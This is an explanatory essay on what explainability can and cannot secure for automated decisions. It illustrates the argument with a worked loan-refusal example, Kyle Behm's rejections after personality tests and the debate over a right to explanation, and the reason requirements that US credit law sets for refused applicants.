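# What explainability can and cannot guarantee for algorithmic decisions

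## What explaining an automated decision means

Explainability is the principle that people should be able to learn how and why a computer system reached a decision about them. An automated decision here means any decision about a person that the system makes or largely determines, such as whether a bank grants a loan, whom an employer interviews, or who receives a welfare payment. Researchers who develop ways to explain these systems call their field explainable AI, or XAI, a name that goes back to a 2016 call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Legislators have also taken up the principle, most prominently in the European Union.

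Many automated decision systems use models so large that nobody, including their developers, can follow how a particular input led to a particular output. An organisation that uses such a system to refuse someone a loan or a job seems to owe that person more than the result, but it is less clear what else it should provide. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* and found that writers give "explanation" and "justification" different meanings in different contexts. Neither of the two main European laws on the matter defines "explanation".

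### One refusal and five questions

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a small loan. She earns 900 euros a month, has a steady job and has defaulted on a debt twice in recent years. The bank's software rates her as too risky, and the bank turns her down. In the terms used in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018), the bank is the decision-maker and she is the decision-subject.

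An applicant refused by a bank's automated system might first want to know what data the bank held on her and how often the system makes mistakes. This is a request for transparency, which means access to facts about a system, such as its data, rules, code or error rates. If she asks why the bank refused her, she wants an explanation, which is an account of how or why the system produced its output, addressed to someone who should understand it. If she asks whether the bank was right to refuse her, she wants a justification, meaning the reasons why a decision, or the use of the system at all, is acceptable. If she asks who can change the decision, she is asking about contestability, the ability to challenge a past decision and have it reviewed or reversed. If she asks what to do before applying again, she wants recourse, the ability to get a better decision in future by changing her circumstances.

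A bank can satisfy any one of these requests without satisfying the others. If it published its code and error rates, an applicant it refused still wouldn't know which facts about her led to the refusal. A letter naming her two defaults and her low income would explain the refusal, but she wouldn't learn from it how often the system makes mistakes.

Such a letter may be true and still leave her asking who decided that 900 euros was too little. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to defend its limit, for instance by showing that it keeps borrowers out of debts they cannot repay. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying a decision with an imaginary system for allocating donor organs. Its rules are simple, public and sensible, except for one that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports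 car. Everyone can understand this system completely, and that understanding would make people stop trusting it.

Babic and colleagues also argue the converse, that a decision can be well justified even when nobody can explain it. Doctors recommended paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because trials and regulators had given them grounds to rely on it. A bank might defend an opaque model with an excellent record in the same way. The analogy is fair for the model as a whole but weaker for an individual applicant. A patient will notice if the drug fails because she is still in pain, whereas an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan never gets to show that she would have repaid it. Huang and Grote (2026) make a similar distinction in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They reserve "justification" for the use of a model on a whole population,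 which experts can defend by citing its track record, and treat a challenge to one decision as a separate matter that needs separate information.

Contesting a decision also requires a way to appeal it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, notes that a good record of a decision is a precondition for contesting it, since nobody can dispute a rule or an input that was never written down, but that the record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so. The applicant may receive a clear and accurate letter and find that the bank has no appeals desk. Less commonly, she may be able to appeal without an explanation. If the two defaults belong to another woman of the same name, and the bank lets any applicant submit corrected records and have the software run again, she could get the decision reversed without anyone telling her why she was refused. She would have to guess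 what needed correcting, which is presumably why *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) treats an explanation as a requirement for contesting. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes a formal scale for how strong a ground for reversal an explanation can supply.

Huang and Grote show why recourse and contestability differ, even though either might end with the applicant getting her loan. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision as sound and cooperates with it, whereas one who contests it suspects an error and is in effect the bank's adversary. They therefore need different facts. Advice for a future application is only useful if it concerns things she can change, such as her savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot easily change, such as her age or race. Both can take the form of a counterfactual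 explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. "You would have got the loan had you earned 100 euros more" gives her a way to qualify next time, whereas "you would have got the loan had you been white" gives her grounds to contest the decision. If the defaults on her file are not hers, following the first explanation would mean earning more to make up for the bank's mistake.

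### From facts about a person to a refusal

An explanation has to describe how the bank's system turned the application into a decision. The bank has records of past borrowers, including whether each repaid. A computer program uses these records to build a predictive model, a formula that relates what the bank knew about those borrowers to whether they repaid. The model's inputs, such as income, employment and past defaults, are called features. When the new application arrives, the model turns the applicant's features into a score, commonly an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that she will default. The bank refuses the loan if her score is above a threshold it set in advance.

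Tajouri and colleagues give a formula simple enough to work out by hand. It adds 0.5 to the risk score for each recent default, and subtracts 0.2 times the applicant's income and 0.3 times the quality of her credit history. The score rises with risk but is not a probability. Suppose income and credit history are measured on scales from 0 to 1, and our applicant has 0.3 for income and 0.2 for credit history. Her two defaults add 1.0, and her income and credit history subtract 0.06 each, so her score is 0.88. This is above the bank's threshold of 0.6, so the bank refuses her application.

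She would have scored 0.38 and got the loan if she had one default fewer, but even the highest income on the scale would have given her 0.74 and a rejection. Under this formula, it would therefore be false to tell her that earning another 100 euros a month would get her the loan. That explanation would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of what the system did.

But the formula is only part of the decision. If the bank raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the same woman would get her loan with the same score. The threshold reflects how much risk the bank is willing to take, and somebody at the bank chose it. People also chose which past borrowers the model should learn from and what it should predict, and the second choice can go badly wrong. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs, which can differ widely from costs. An explanation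 of how her features produced 0.88 covers none of these choices. Often an employee makes the final decision, and then the applicant would also need to know how that employee interpreted the score, because the employee may have judged well despite a doubtful score or badly despite a sound one.

A local explanation concerns one output, for example that two defaults were the main reason the bank refused this applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, for example that defaults generally count for more than income. The applicant will mostly want a local explanation. A regulator who suspects that the bank turns away too many young people with modest but steady earnings needs a global one, because no single refusal letter, however accurate, would reveal that pattern.

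The hand-worked formula is an interpretable model because a person can follow its calculation directly and get both the local and the global explanation from it. Many models are not interpretable. If the bank used a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, it would need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common method is to make small changes to the applicant's data, measure how the network's score changes, and fit a simple formula that approximates the network for cases similar to hers.

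Babic and colleagues regard the resulting explanation as a rationalisation. In their example, Steve, a refused applicant, receives a simple formula that gives the correct answer in his case, but another applicant, Stacey, would receive a different formula from the same network. The formulas differ because a straight line can touch a curve at a point but cannot stay close to it along its whole length. This objection seems to me too easy, because the method is only meant to give a local account, and the network may really weigh income differently for Steve and for Stacey.

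[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip and should read: "This objection is too easily won against a method that only ever promised a local account, since a network may really weigh income differently for Steve and for Stacey."]

The more serious worry is that Steve has only his formula, so he cannot tell how closely it matches the network or how different a case can be from his own before the formula stops holding. An interpretable model removes that worry, and if it performs as well as the opaque one, the bank has little excuse for not using it. Babic and colleagues doubt that an interpretable model can always perform as well, especially on text or images.

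### Explicability, and the claim that explanation is not enough

The best-known statement of explainability as an ethical principle is in *AI4People*, by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018). They compared six published sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that most fitted four established headings from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. All six sets also included some form of the demand to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, which had no counterpart among those headings. Floridi and colleagues called this demand explicability and divided it into intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

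Floridi and colleagues valued explanation chiefly because it supports their other principles. People cannot exercise autonomy in handing a decision to a machine unless they know how the machine would act in their place. Justice requires someone to answer for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of why it happened. Explanation also bears on power, because a small group of people designs systems that shape the lives of nearly everyone else. Floridi and colleagues did not expect explanation to achieve all this alone, and they recommended a separate process of redress, perhaps with an ombudsperson, that would draw on the explanations.

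Telling an applicant who is responsible for a decision does not make a bank accountable in Binns's sense. The bank can do that much by naming the department in charge of its scoring software. To be accountable, it must also offer her a justification, and it may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate.

As Brandes reports, the computer scientists Henin and Le Métayer argued in 2021 that explainability does not suffice to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. An explanation is descriptive and intrinsic, meaning that it conveys what happened inside the system, whereas a justification is normative and extrinsic because it measures the outcome against an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical norm. If the bank tells our applicant that her debts exceed 45% of her income, it has explained the refusal.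 It begins to justify the refusal when it adds that consumer credit rules forbid lending above that ratio to prevent over-indebtedness, and she can then check whether the rules contain such a limit.

Tajouri and colleagues accept the distinction but drop the outside standard. In their view, a justification aims to win the reasoned agreement of the person who receives it. This takes the applicant seriously, but they acknowledge that applicants might well agree with a stated reason that hides the real one. In their example, a company rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when its real purpose is to keep out poorer candidates. An outside standard gives a third party something to test the company's conduct against, which is a strong reason to keep Henin and Le Métayer's version.

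French university admissions offer some practical support for the argument. Since 2018, a national platform called Parcoursup has matched students to courses using a well-understood procedure. Tajouri and colleagues report roughly 23,000 appeals a year to the regional education authorities. They describe rejected students who do not dispute that the platform is legal but complain that their good marks should have earned them a place. Explaining the matching procedure does not address that complaint. The case is an imperfect test, however, because universities apply their own criteria, some of them through local algorithms, and often disclose little about how they select. Some of the anger may therefore come from missing explanations rather than from the limits of explanation.

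Any explained decision can accordingly be put to four questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Was the explanation faithful? The text of an explanation cannot settle this. Brandes built automatic checks for decision records and found that a false record could pass every one of them, so somebody has to compare the account with the system itself.

2. Could its reader understand it? A table of numerical contributions may serve the engineer who maintains the model and be useless to the applicant. The way to find out is to try the explanation on the people who will receive it.

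3. Could the decision-subject use it to get a review or a change? The answer depends as much on the decision-maker's procedures as on the wording, and a route to a better result next year is no substitute for a review of this year's refusal.

4. Did it show that the decision was justified? Here the explanation supplies at most the facts. Someone must still set them against a standard that the decision-maker did not invent for the occasion, and Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that this duty belongs with public institutions, because individual challenges cannot by themselves put right a fault that runs through a whole system.

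## Kyle Behm's job applications and the argument for a right to explanation

Philosophers debating whether decision-makers owe people an explanation at all have drawn on the case of Kyle Behm, an American job-seeker. In 2012 Behm, an engineering student at Mercer University in Georgia, applied online for hourly jobs at seven companies, including the supermarket chain Kroger, the pet-shop chain PetSmart and the home-improvement retailer Lowe's. He had done similar work before and had a personal connection at his local Kroger store, but all seven companies turned him down.

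Lauren Weber and Elizabeth Dwoskin told Behm's story in *Are workplace personality tests fair?* (The Wall Street Journal, 2014). His applications involved personality tests. Kroger's had about 80 questions on how strongly applicants agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful" and "You have no big worries". Software turned the answers to such tests into a score, sometimes a rating of red, yellow or green, and applicants rated red rarely got an interview. A Kroger employee told Behm that he had scored red, which indicated that he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before the rejections. He had not told Kroger, and the law did not require him to.

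Behm's father, a retired corporate lawyer, contacted all seven companies. Most denied fault but suggested they could find Kyle a job if he agreed not to take legal action. Father and son wanted the companies to change how they hired, so they filed discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. The agency added the charges against Kroger and PetSmart to an existing investigation of personality tests, and in 2014 it was still reviewing the charges against the other five.

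By then Kroger had cut its test to 12 personality-related statements and dropped many of the questions that had troubled the Behms, though it declined to comment on the changes. Lowe's changed its online screening in December 2017 to make its jobs more accessible to people with mental health disabilities, according to the Bazelon Center, an advocacy organisation that worked with the company on the change. Crediting Behm's complaint with either change would be a guess. But he had got from a stray remark to a federal investigation without any company explaining its decision to him, which is a problem for the argument that people in his position need a right to explanation.

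### Informed self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends such a right and uses Behm's case to do it. Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a right is a limit on what individuals or institutions may choose to do. Since limits of this kind are a burden, a proposed right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost, meaning a cost that nobody affected could reasonably reject. The argument can be set out as follows:

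Premise 1: People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot avoid.

Premise 2: Opaque decision-making threatens that interest.

Premise 3: Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.

Premise 4: Institutions can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.

Conclusion: People have a right to explanation against those institutions.

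Vredenburgh uses "informed self-advocacy" to mean being able to tell those in charge what one needs and cares about, and to pursue it under the institution's rules. It includes having a say in what the rules are, as when a US government agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. Once rules are in force, a person needs the forward-looking ability to plan around them, for instance by spending several years gaining the qualifications for a post, and the backward-looking ability to discover a mistake or an unfair decision and get it corrected. These abilities correspond roughly to recourse and contestability, and Vredenburgh argues that the first depends on the second. It makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a profession if an error that nobody will correct may shut you out of it.

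Vredenburgh argues that only hierarchical and non-voluntary institutions owe people what they need to advocate for themselves. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others and can apply them for bad reasons, while knowledge of the rules is scattered among many offices. An institution is non-voluntary if it unavoidably exercises coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods that people cannot reasonably do without. Its legitimacy and fairness then depend on whether the people under it can advocate for themselves. A state may punish someone only if he had the chance to obey the law, and a competition for scarce places is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to learn what it takes to win. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, never learns what crime he is accused of, so he had no chance to avoid it and cannot prove his innocence.

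The threat in the second premise comes from the same power and complexity. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh adds that a bureaucracy can be just as opaque without a computer, and the argument covers both kinds of bureaucracy.

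For the third premise, Vredenburgh has to say what kind of explanation people need. To challenge a decision or comment on a rule, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it to them. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation, which combines an explanation with the beginnings of a justification. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers to repay. Neither purpose requires reconstructing how a model processed a particular application, which is what much of explainable AI tries to do. General causal advice also encourages people to become more reliable borrowers instead of improving the figure the bank measures.

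One objection is that Behm's red score already gave him enough evidence for a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position whose fathers are not lawyers would not have complained, because it is hard for a non-expert to see what is wrong with using a given piece of information. Someone who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one. Some applicants don't learn even that much. *Screening Out Neurodiversity* describes Lydia Brown, who is autistic and who applied in high school for many jobs that required a personality test. Brown got none of them and still does not know why. This case supports the demand for information better than the demand for explanations in particular, since just being told "you scored red" might have been enough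 to send Brown to a lawyer. The argument for explanations therefore depends on Vredenburgh's point about expertise.

The fourth premise faces a dilemma about cost. An accurate account of a complex system may be too complicated to use, and a simple one may be false. An account tailored to each person would cost the decision-maker too much. Vredenburgh answers that people need only a high-level description of the rules, along with free experts and advocates to help them use it. The organisation may keep its complex model and explain it with a simpler one whose answers experts have checked against the original's. But it must not use a system if the stakes are high, the system distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. Explanations may be more abstract when a system distributes benefits.

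This scheme does surprisingly little for Behm himself. Vredenburgh treats a single employer's decision as lower stakes than a refusal of credit, and accepts the approach of US discrimination law, which requires an employer to justify a hiring practice once a troubling statistical pattern has come to light. Behm would then have had a claim to an explanation only after somebody had found the pattern, rather than to a letter of reasons with each rejection. Vredenburgh acknowledges this in a note, which leaves open how many hiring decisions require an explanation.

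### Autonomy and dignity

Vredenburgh's argument appeals mainly to autonomy, meaning a person's ability to plan and run his own life. If Behm had known for certain that personality tests were keeping him from getting interviews, he could have looked for employers that didn't use them. Whole Foods, for example, had dropped its tests in 2007 after managers noticed that people who passed sometimes lacked basic food preparation skills. Behm could also have given more agreeable answers, though he told The Wall Street Journal he had thought that neither necessary nor really ethical.

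According to the argument from dignity, people who decide something important about a person owe him reasons because he can understand and answer them. Deciding on his application without explanation treats him as an object. On this view, explanation is part of treating him properly, whatever he does with it.

The appeals to planning and to dignity usually support the same conclusion. Separating them requires a case in which an explanation could change nothing, and such a case is hard to imagine. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an insurer that rejects a patient's request because of a pre-existing condition. The patient cannot get rid of the condition, but she can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the health system, so the explanation still serves her autonomy. The appeal to planning fails only when the explanation would make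 no difference to anything she might do, about this decision or any other. Suppose that Behm had asked Kroger for its reasons twenty years later, when he had a career in engineering, no wish to work in a shop and no legal claim left. He could hardly have used the answer to plan anything, so if Kroger still owed him one, the reason would be his dignity.

Some philosophers would resist such a clean separation. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, argue that access to information is integral to respecting autonomy, and one can fail to respect a person's capacity to run his own life even when he would have done nothing with the information. That is plausible, but the argument is then about dignity, even though it uses the word "autonomy".

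The dignity argument also supports a different kind of explanation. Kroger would have to give Behm the reasons it actually acted on. Tips on passing the test would not be enough, and neither would a true but convenient sentence from the legal department, even if Behm found it useful. The argument's weakness is that it doesn't establish how much an employer has to say. A large chain may reject thousands of applicants in a month, and the argument applies equally to all of them. The self-advocacy argument at least has a natural limit, since a person needs only enough information to act on.

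### Four objections

Taylor accepts that access to explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can supply the right ones. Explaining an event means, at least in part, identifying something that made a difference to it, at the level of detail that suits the person asking. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. That might be true without telling her what she wants to know, because a bank could value a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing or merely as a sign of wealth. Only the reason behind the criterion shows whether it is fair. But software has no reasons, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained. In very complex models, even the factor that made the difference may be impossible to identify.

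The last difficulty is the easiest to meet. Huang and Grote point out that one can find counterfactual explanations without opening the model, and that under certain conditions these do capture what made the difference. Even if software has no reasons, the people who use it do. Someone at Kroger chose to use the test and to let its results count against applicants. Taylor allows that a system may reflect its owner's reasons "by proxy", but objects that companies usually keep those hidden as well. They do, but this is a poor argument against a right meant to make them disclose those reasons. Kroger, unlike a cloud, had reasons and declined to discuss them. The objection still holds when a trained model relies on a correlation between certain answers and good sales that nobody can explain, because the company can then offer only the model's track record.

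Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, however it works. This approach works well for harms that show up in statistics, but it would have served Behm poorly. Test sellers said their own studies had found no adverse effect by race or gender, while researchers had done little work on disability. An auditor would have struggled to measure the tests' effect on disabled applicants from hiring records alone, since applicants like Behm had no duty to disclose a diagnosis.

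The double-standard objection is that critics demand more of machines than of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and suspect that people set the bar for automated systems too high because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A store manager who disliked Behm's application form might not have said why, or even known why. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) likewise see no justification for demanding more of certain automated decisions than of similar areas of social and scientific policy. They conclude that a right to explanation is, in most cases, unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a worse way than others to achieve what its defenders want.

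Vredenburgh's argument avoids the charge of a double standard because it applies to human bureaucracies too. The charge also has a weakness. Hill sets out its premises in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* in order to reject it. One premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Another is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. But both could still be too opaque, just as two surgeons could wash their hands equally often and neither wash enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

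Behm's applications suggest one reason why they might. The same firm, Unicru, had created the tests that Kroger and PetSmart used. Seven managers would have had different prejudices, and one of them might have hired him. Companies that buy the same test can all repeat the same mistaken judgement. Vredenburgh similarly argues that if banks have to use several credit-scoring models, a detailed explanation of any one matters less.

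Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. It is hard to know how rare they are while employers tell applicants so little. For *Essential Work* (2021), a study of hiring for hourly jobs at large employers, the research and advocacy group Upturn applied for jobs itself and received minimal feedback. Rarity is also a strange reason to deny a right, since people have a right to appeal against a criminal conviction even though most never need it. It is a better reason to make the right easy to honour, for instance by giving explanations to those who ask for them.

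Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that laypeople cannot make real use of explanations. As Huang and Grote report their view, reading an explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and independent institutions should instead establish that a system is safe, as they do for medicines. The obvious reply is Vredenburgh's proposal to provide free experts, and Behm's story supports it because he had an expert at home. Huang and Grote compare a caseworker in this role to a physician whose patient has unexplained headaches. The patient knows her own habits better than anyone but not which of them matter, and the physician knows what to ask. A caseworker who had heard about Behm's diagnosis and earlier jobs would have thought to ask about the personality test.

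Vredenburgh expects the cost to be manageable, because most of what a good caseworker knows is about the institution and so helps many clients, whose cases may also reveal a pattern. But if a right to explanation works only with a caseworker, it is largely a right to a caseworker, and a government that required the letters without funding the staff would achieve very little. Certification by experts is still not a full substitute, because a test may be sound overall and wrong about Behm.

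A last group of critics agree that decision-makers owe people something but think Vredenburgh has misidentified why. *What we owe to decision-subjects*, by Behrends, Basl and Grant, argues that decision-makers have duties of consideration, which concern both what they make the effort to learn and how they act on it, and that an opaque system is objectionable when using it violates those duties. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) argues that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. Seth Lazar, whom Taylor discusses, starts from power and holds that people must be able to determine whether those who exercise it do so legitimately.

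Behm's own complaint fits the duty of consideration rather well. He said that his disorder had never been an issue in his earlier jobs, and that the companies would have known this if they had contacted any of his references. He objected to how little they had looked at, and even a perfectly clear explanation of the red score would not have answered that objection. The best reply on Vredenburgh's behalf is that Behm would need an explanation to find out whether the companies had fulfilled their duty of consideration, and he could not enforce the duty without knowing that. If that is right, self-advocacy is a good guide to what a company should disclose, even if it is not the whole reason that companies wrong people by failing to explain their decisions.

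### What Behm would still have had to prove

If Kroger had given Behm the explanation that Vredenburgh recommends, it would have included a rule, perhaps that the company interviews nobody rated red, and a reason, that such applicants may neglect customers when they are upset. Behm already knew much of this from the Kroger employee. He had nothing comparable from the other six companies, and he could have learned from an explanation whether they had rejected him because of a test score or for a quite different reason, such as the hours he could work.

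Huang and Grote note that Behm's case depended on whether a better test score would have got him an interview. If not, it is hard to see what complaint he had about the test. If so, he still had to show that his illness had caused the low score and that the illness had little or no bearing on how well he would do the job.

An explanation of the scoring software could not have established that Behm's illness lowered his score. Kroger did not know about the diagnosis, so it was not an input, and nobody could have removed it to see whether the score changed. A breakdown of the score might have shown Behm which answers had counted against him, but he would still have needed evidence, probably from a psychiatrist, that bipolar disorder had shaped those answers. On the second point, his record in earlier jobs was better evidence than anything the companies could have sent him. Huang and Grote observe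 that another applicant with the same low score but a work history damaged by illness could receive an identical explanation and be unable to use it.

The law may have required somewhat less of Behm than the philosophers do. Christopher Kuczynski, a lawyer at the EEOC, told The Wall Street Journal that if an impairment affects a person's results and an employer uses them to exclude that person, the employer has to defend its use of the test, even if the test was lawful and correctly administered. Once Behm had linked his score to his illness, much of the burden would have passed to the companies, which would have had difficulty defending their use of the tests. Deniz Ones, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, says such tests have some predictive value, but academic studies have found at most a small connection between individual personality traits and performance at work.

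Behm might also have argued that the test was a medical examination, which US disability law does not allow employers to require before they make a job offer. In Karraker, a case described in Crowell & Moring's *Do You Often Have A Hard Time Getting Out Of Bed*, a federal appeals court applied that label to a psychological test that a company had used in deciding promotions, even though no psychologist had interpreted the results. The makers had designed the test at least partly to reveal mental illness, and it hurt the prospects of people with a mental disability. To use this argument, Behm would have had to show what the makers of his test had designed it to detect. The vendor held the relevant documents, and Kronos, which administered the Kroger and PetSmart tests, had opposed the EEOC's efforts in a civil lawsuit to obtain its internal validity studies, so a letter to a rejected applicant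 was not going to include that information.

Everyone who took the test, however, could see its questions. In Rhode Island, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against the drugstore chain CVS over test statements such as "Many people cannot be trusted". State regulators found probable cause that CVS might have broken the law, and in 2011 the company removed the questions and settled without admitting wrongdoing. Regulators can also obtain a remedy for many applicants at once. The EEOC (2026) announced in April that Lori's Gifts, a chain of hospital gift shops, would pay $600,000 to settle a lawsuit that accused it of using unlawful screening criteria companywide since at least 2018.

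## Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

Federal law would have entitled Kyle Behm to the reasons for his refusal if he had applied for a credit card instead of a job. American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before the term "explainable AI" was in use. They must do so under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the detailed rules that put the Act into effect. The Federal Reserve originally wrote those rules. Congress later gave the task to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which published its own edition, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, in 2011.

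Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The duty suits a law against discrimination because a lender that has to state a reason will find it harder to act on a bad one. Lawmakers also wanted to educate borrowers. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) quote a prediction in the legislative history of a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit" for people who learn, for example, that they were refused because they had moved to the area or changed jobs too recently.

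### What a refused applicant receives

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A notice of refusal is called an adverse action notice. The regulation's sample notice, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has spaces for the applicant's name and address, the credit requested and the lender's decision, and a section for the "principal reason(s)". The sample reasons include "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "length of employment" and "bankruptcy". The notice also includes a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination, and the name of the agency that enforces it. A lender may leave the reasons out at first if it tells the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

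Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, under a passage reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. The regulation does not fix how many reasons a lender must give, but notices usually list no more than four because the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that a longer list "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

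Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If software refused the application, the reasons must come from the factors the software used. If the applicant passed the software's test but a loan officer turned her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a middle range where the officer had to decide, they must come from both the software's factors and the officer's review.

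Regulation B is much less strict about making the reasons meaningful to the applicant. A lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt her application, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan, but it need not explain the connection. Vredenburgh's right to explanation would include the main reasons for having a rule, but a lender can comply fully with Regulation B without giving any of them.

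A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, requires the letter to include more information when the lender has relied on a credit report, the record of a person's debts and repayments that a credit reporting agency compiles. The lender must then tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it, according to Federal Trade Commission testimony to the Senate. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her. These factors explain the score and do not count as reasons for the refusal, which the lender must state separately. One letter may therefore contain eight or nine items that explain two different calculations, and an applicant could understandably confuse them.

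### How points become reasons

Many lenders have traditionally scored applicants with a scorecard, a table of points. The lender divides each feature into bands, such as ranges of income, and awards more points to the bands in which past borrowers repaid more often. It adds up the applicant's points and lends if the total reaches a pass mark. A high total favors the applicant, unlike a high risk score in the earlier loan example.

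Suppose the pass mark is 85. An applicant gets 20 points for income, 10 for the length of her credit history and 25 for credit use (how much of her existing credit she has drawn on). Her total is 55, so the lender refuses her.

To name a principal reason, the lender has to compare her points with other applicants'. Her lowest score is the 10 points for credit history, but the scorecard might award few points for history to anyone. Under the commentary, the lender can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below either the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average of all applicants.

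| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Credit use | 25 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 85 | 30 | 110 | 55 |

The applicant's main problem is her credit history if the lender compares her with people who only just passed, but her income if it compares her with all applicants. Either answer complies with the commentary, even though the scorecard, the applicant and the refusal are the same. This may not matter much with three factors, because the lender could list them all. But if a scorecard has a dozen factors and the lender has room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors she is told about.

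Scoring software usually automates the last step by storing a standard phrase, called a reason code, for each factor and printing the phrases for the largest shortfalls. The commentary also permits any other method that produces substantially similar results, which could include newer techniques such as Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its features.

Neither version of the letter would help this applicant much with her next application. Raising her credit history to the average of those near the pass mark would give her 70 points, and raising her income to the average of all applicants would give her 80. The lender would refuse her in both cases. Raising both to the level of the people who just passed would also leave her at 80. She needs 30 more points, but the lender does not have to tell her that in the notice.

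The first method seems better suited to the educational purpose Congress had in mind, because it compares her with people who barely qualified for the loan. In this example, the second compares her with an average applicant who cleared the pass mark by 25 points. However, Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method starts from the pass mark itself, and that it is unclear whether lenders use either one.

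### What a short list leaves out

Principal reasons and counterfactual explanations both name a few features and leave out the rest. Barocas and colleagues argue that the usefulness of such explanations depends on assumptions that lenders rarely defend, including that a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who learns that her income was too low might ask for a raise or move to a better-paid job. If the lender's model also counts length of employment, changing jobs could reduce her chances of approval as much as the higher salary improves them. She would have had no warning, because her length of employment was satisfactory when she applied and so was not among the reasons given.

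Another assumption is that the lender can put different features on one scale. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two would give the same person different explanations. This is less of a problem for a scorecard than for many other models, because points already provide a common scale. But points measure how much a feature affects the score, while the applicant cares about how much effort it would take her to change it, which differs from person to person.

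When explaining a refusal, lenders also have to assume that credit is the only thing at stake for the applicant. Someone who needs a job with better health insurance would be unwise to stay in her current one just to increase her length of employment. Lenders also regularly retrain their models, so an applicant could spend a year doing what the refusal letter implied and then face a different formula. Some legal scholars have proposed that a lender should have to honour a counterfactual explanation as a promise, even if the model has since changed.

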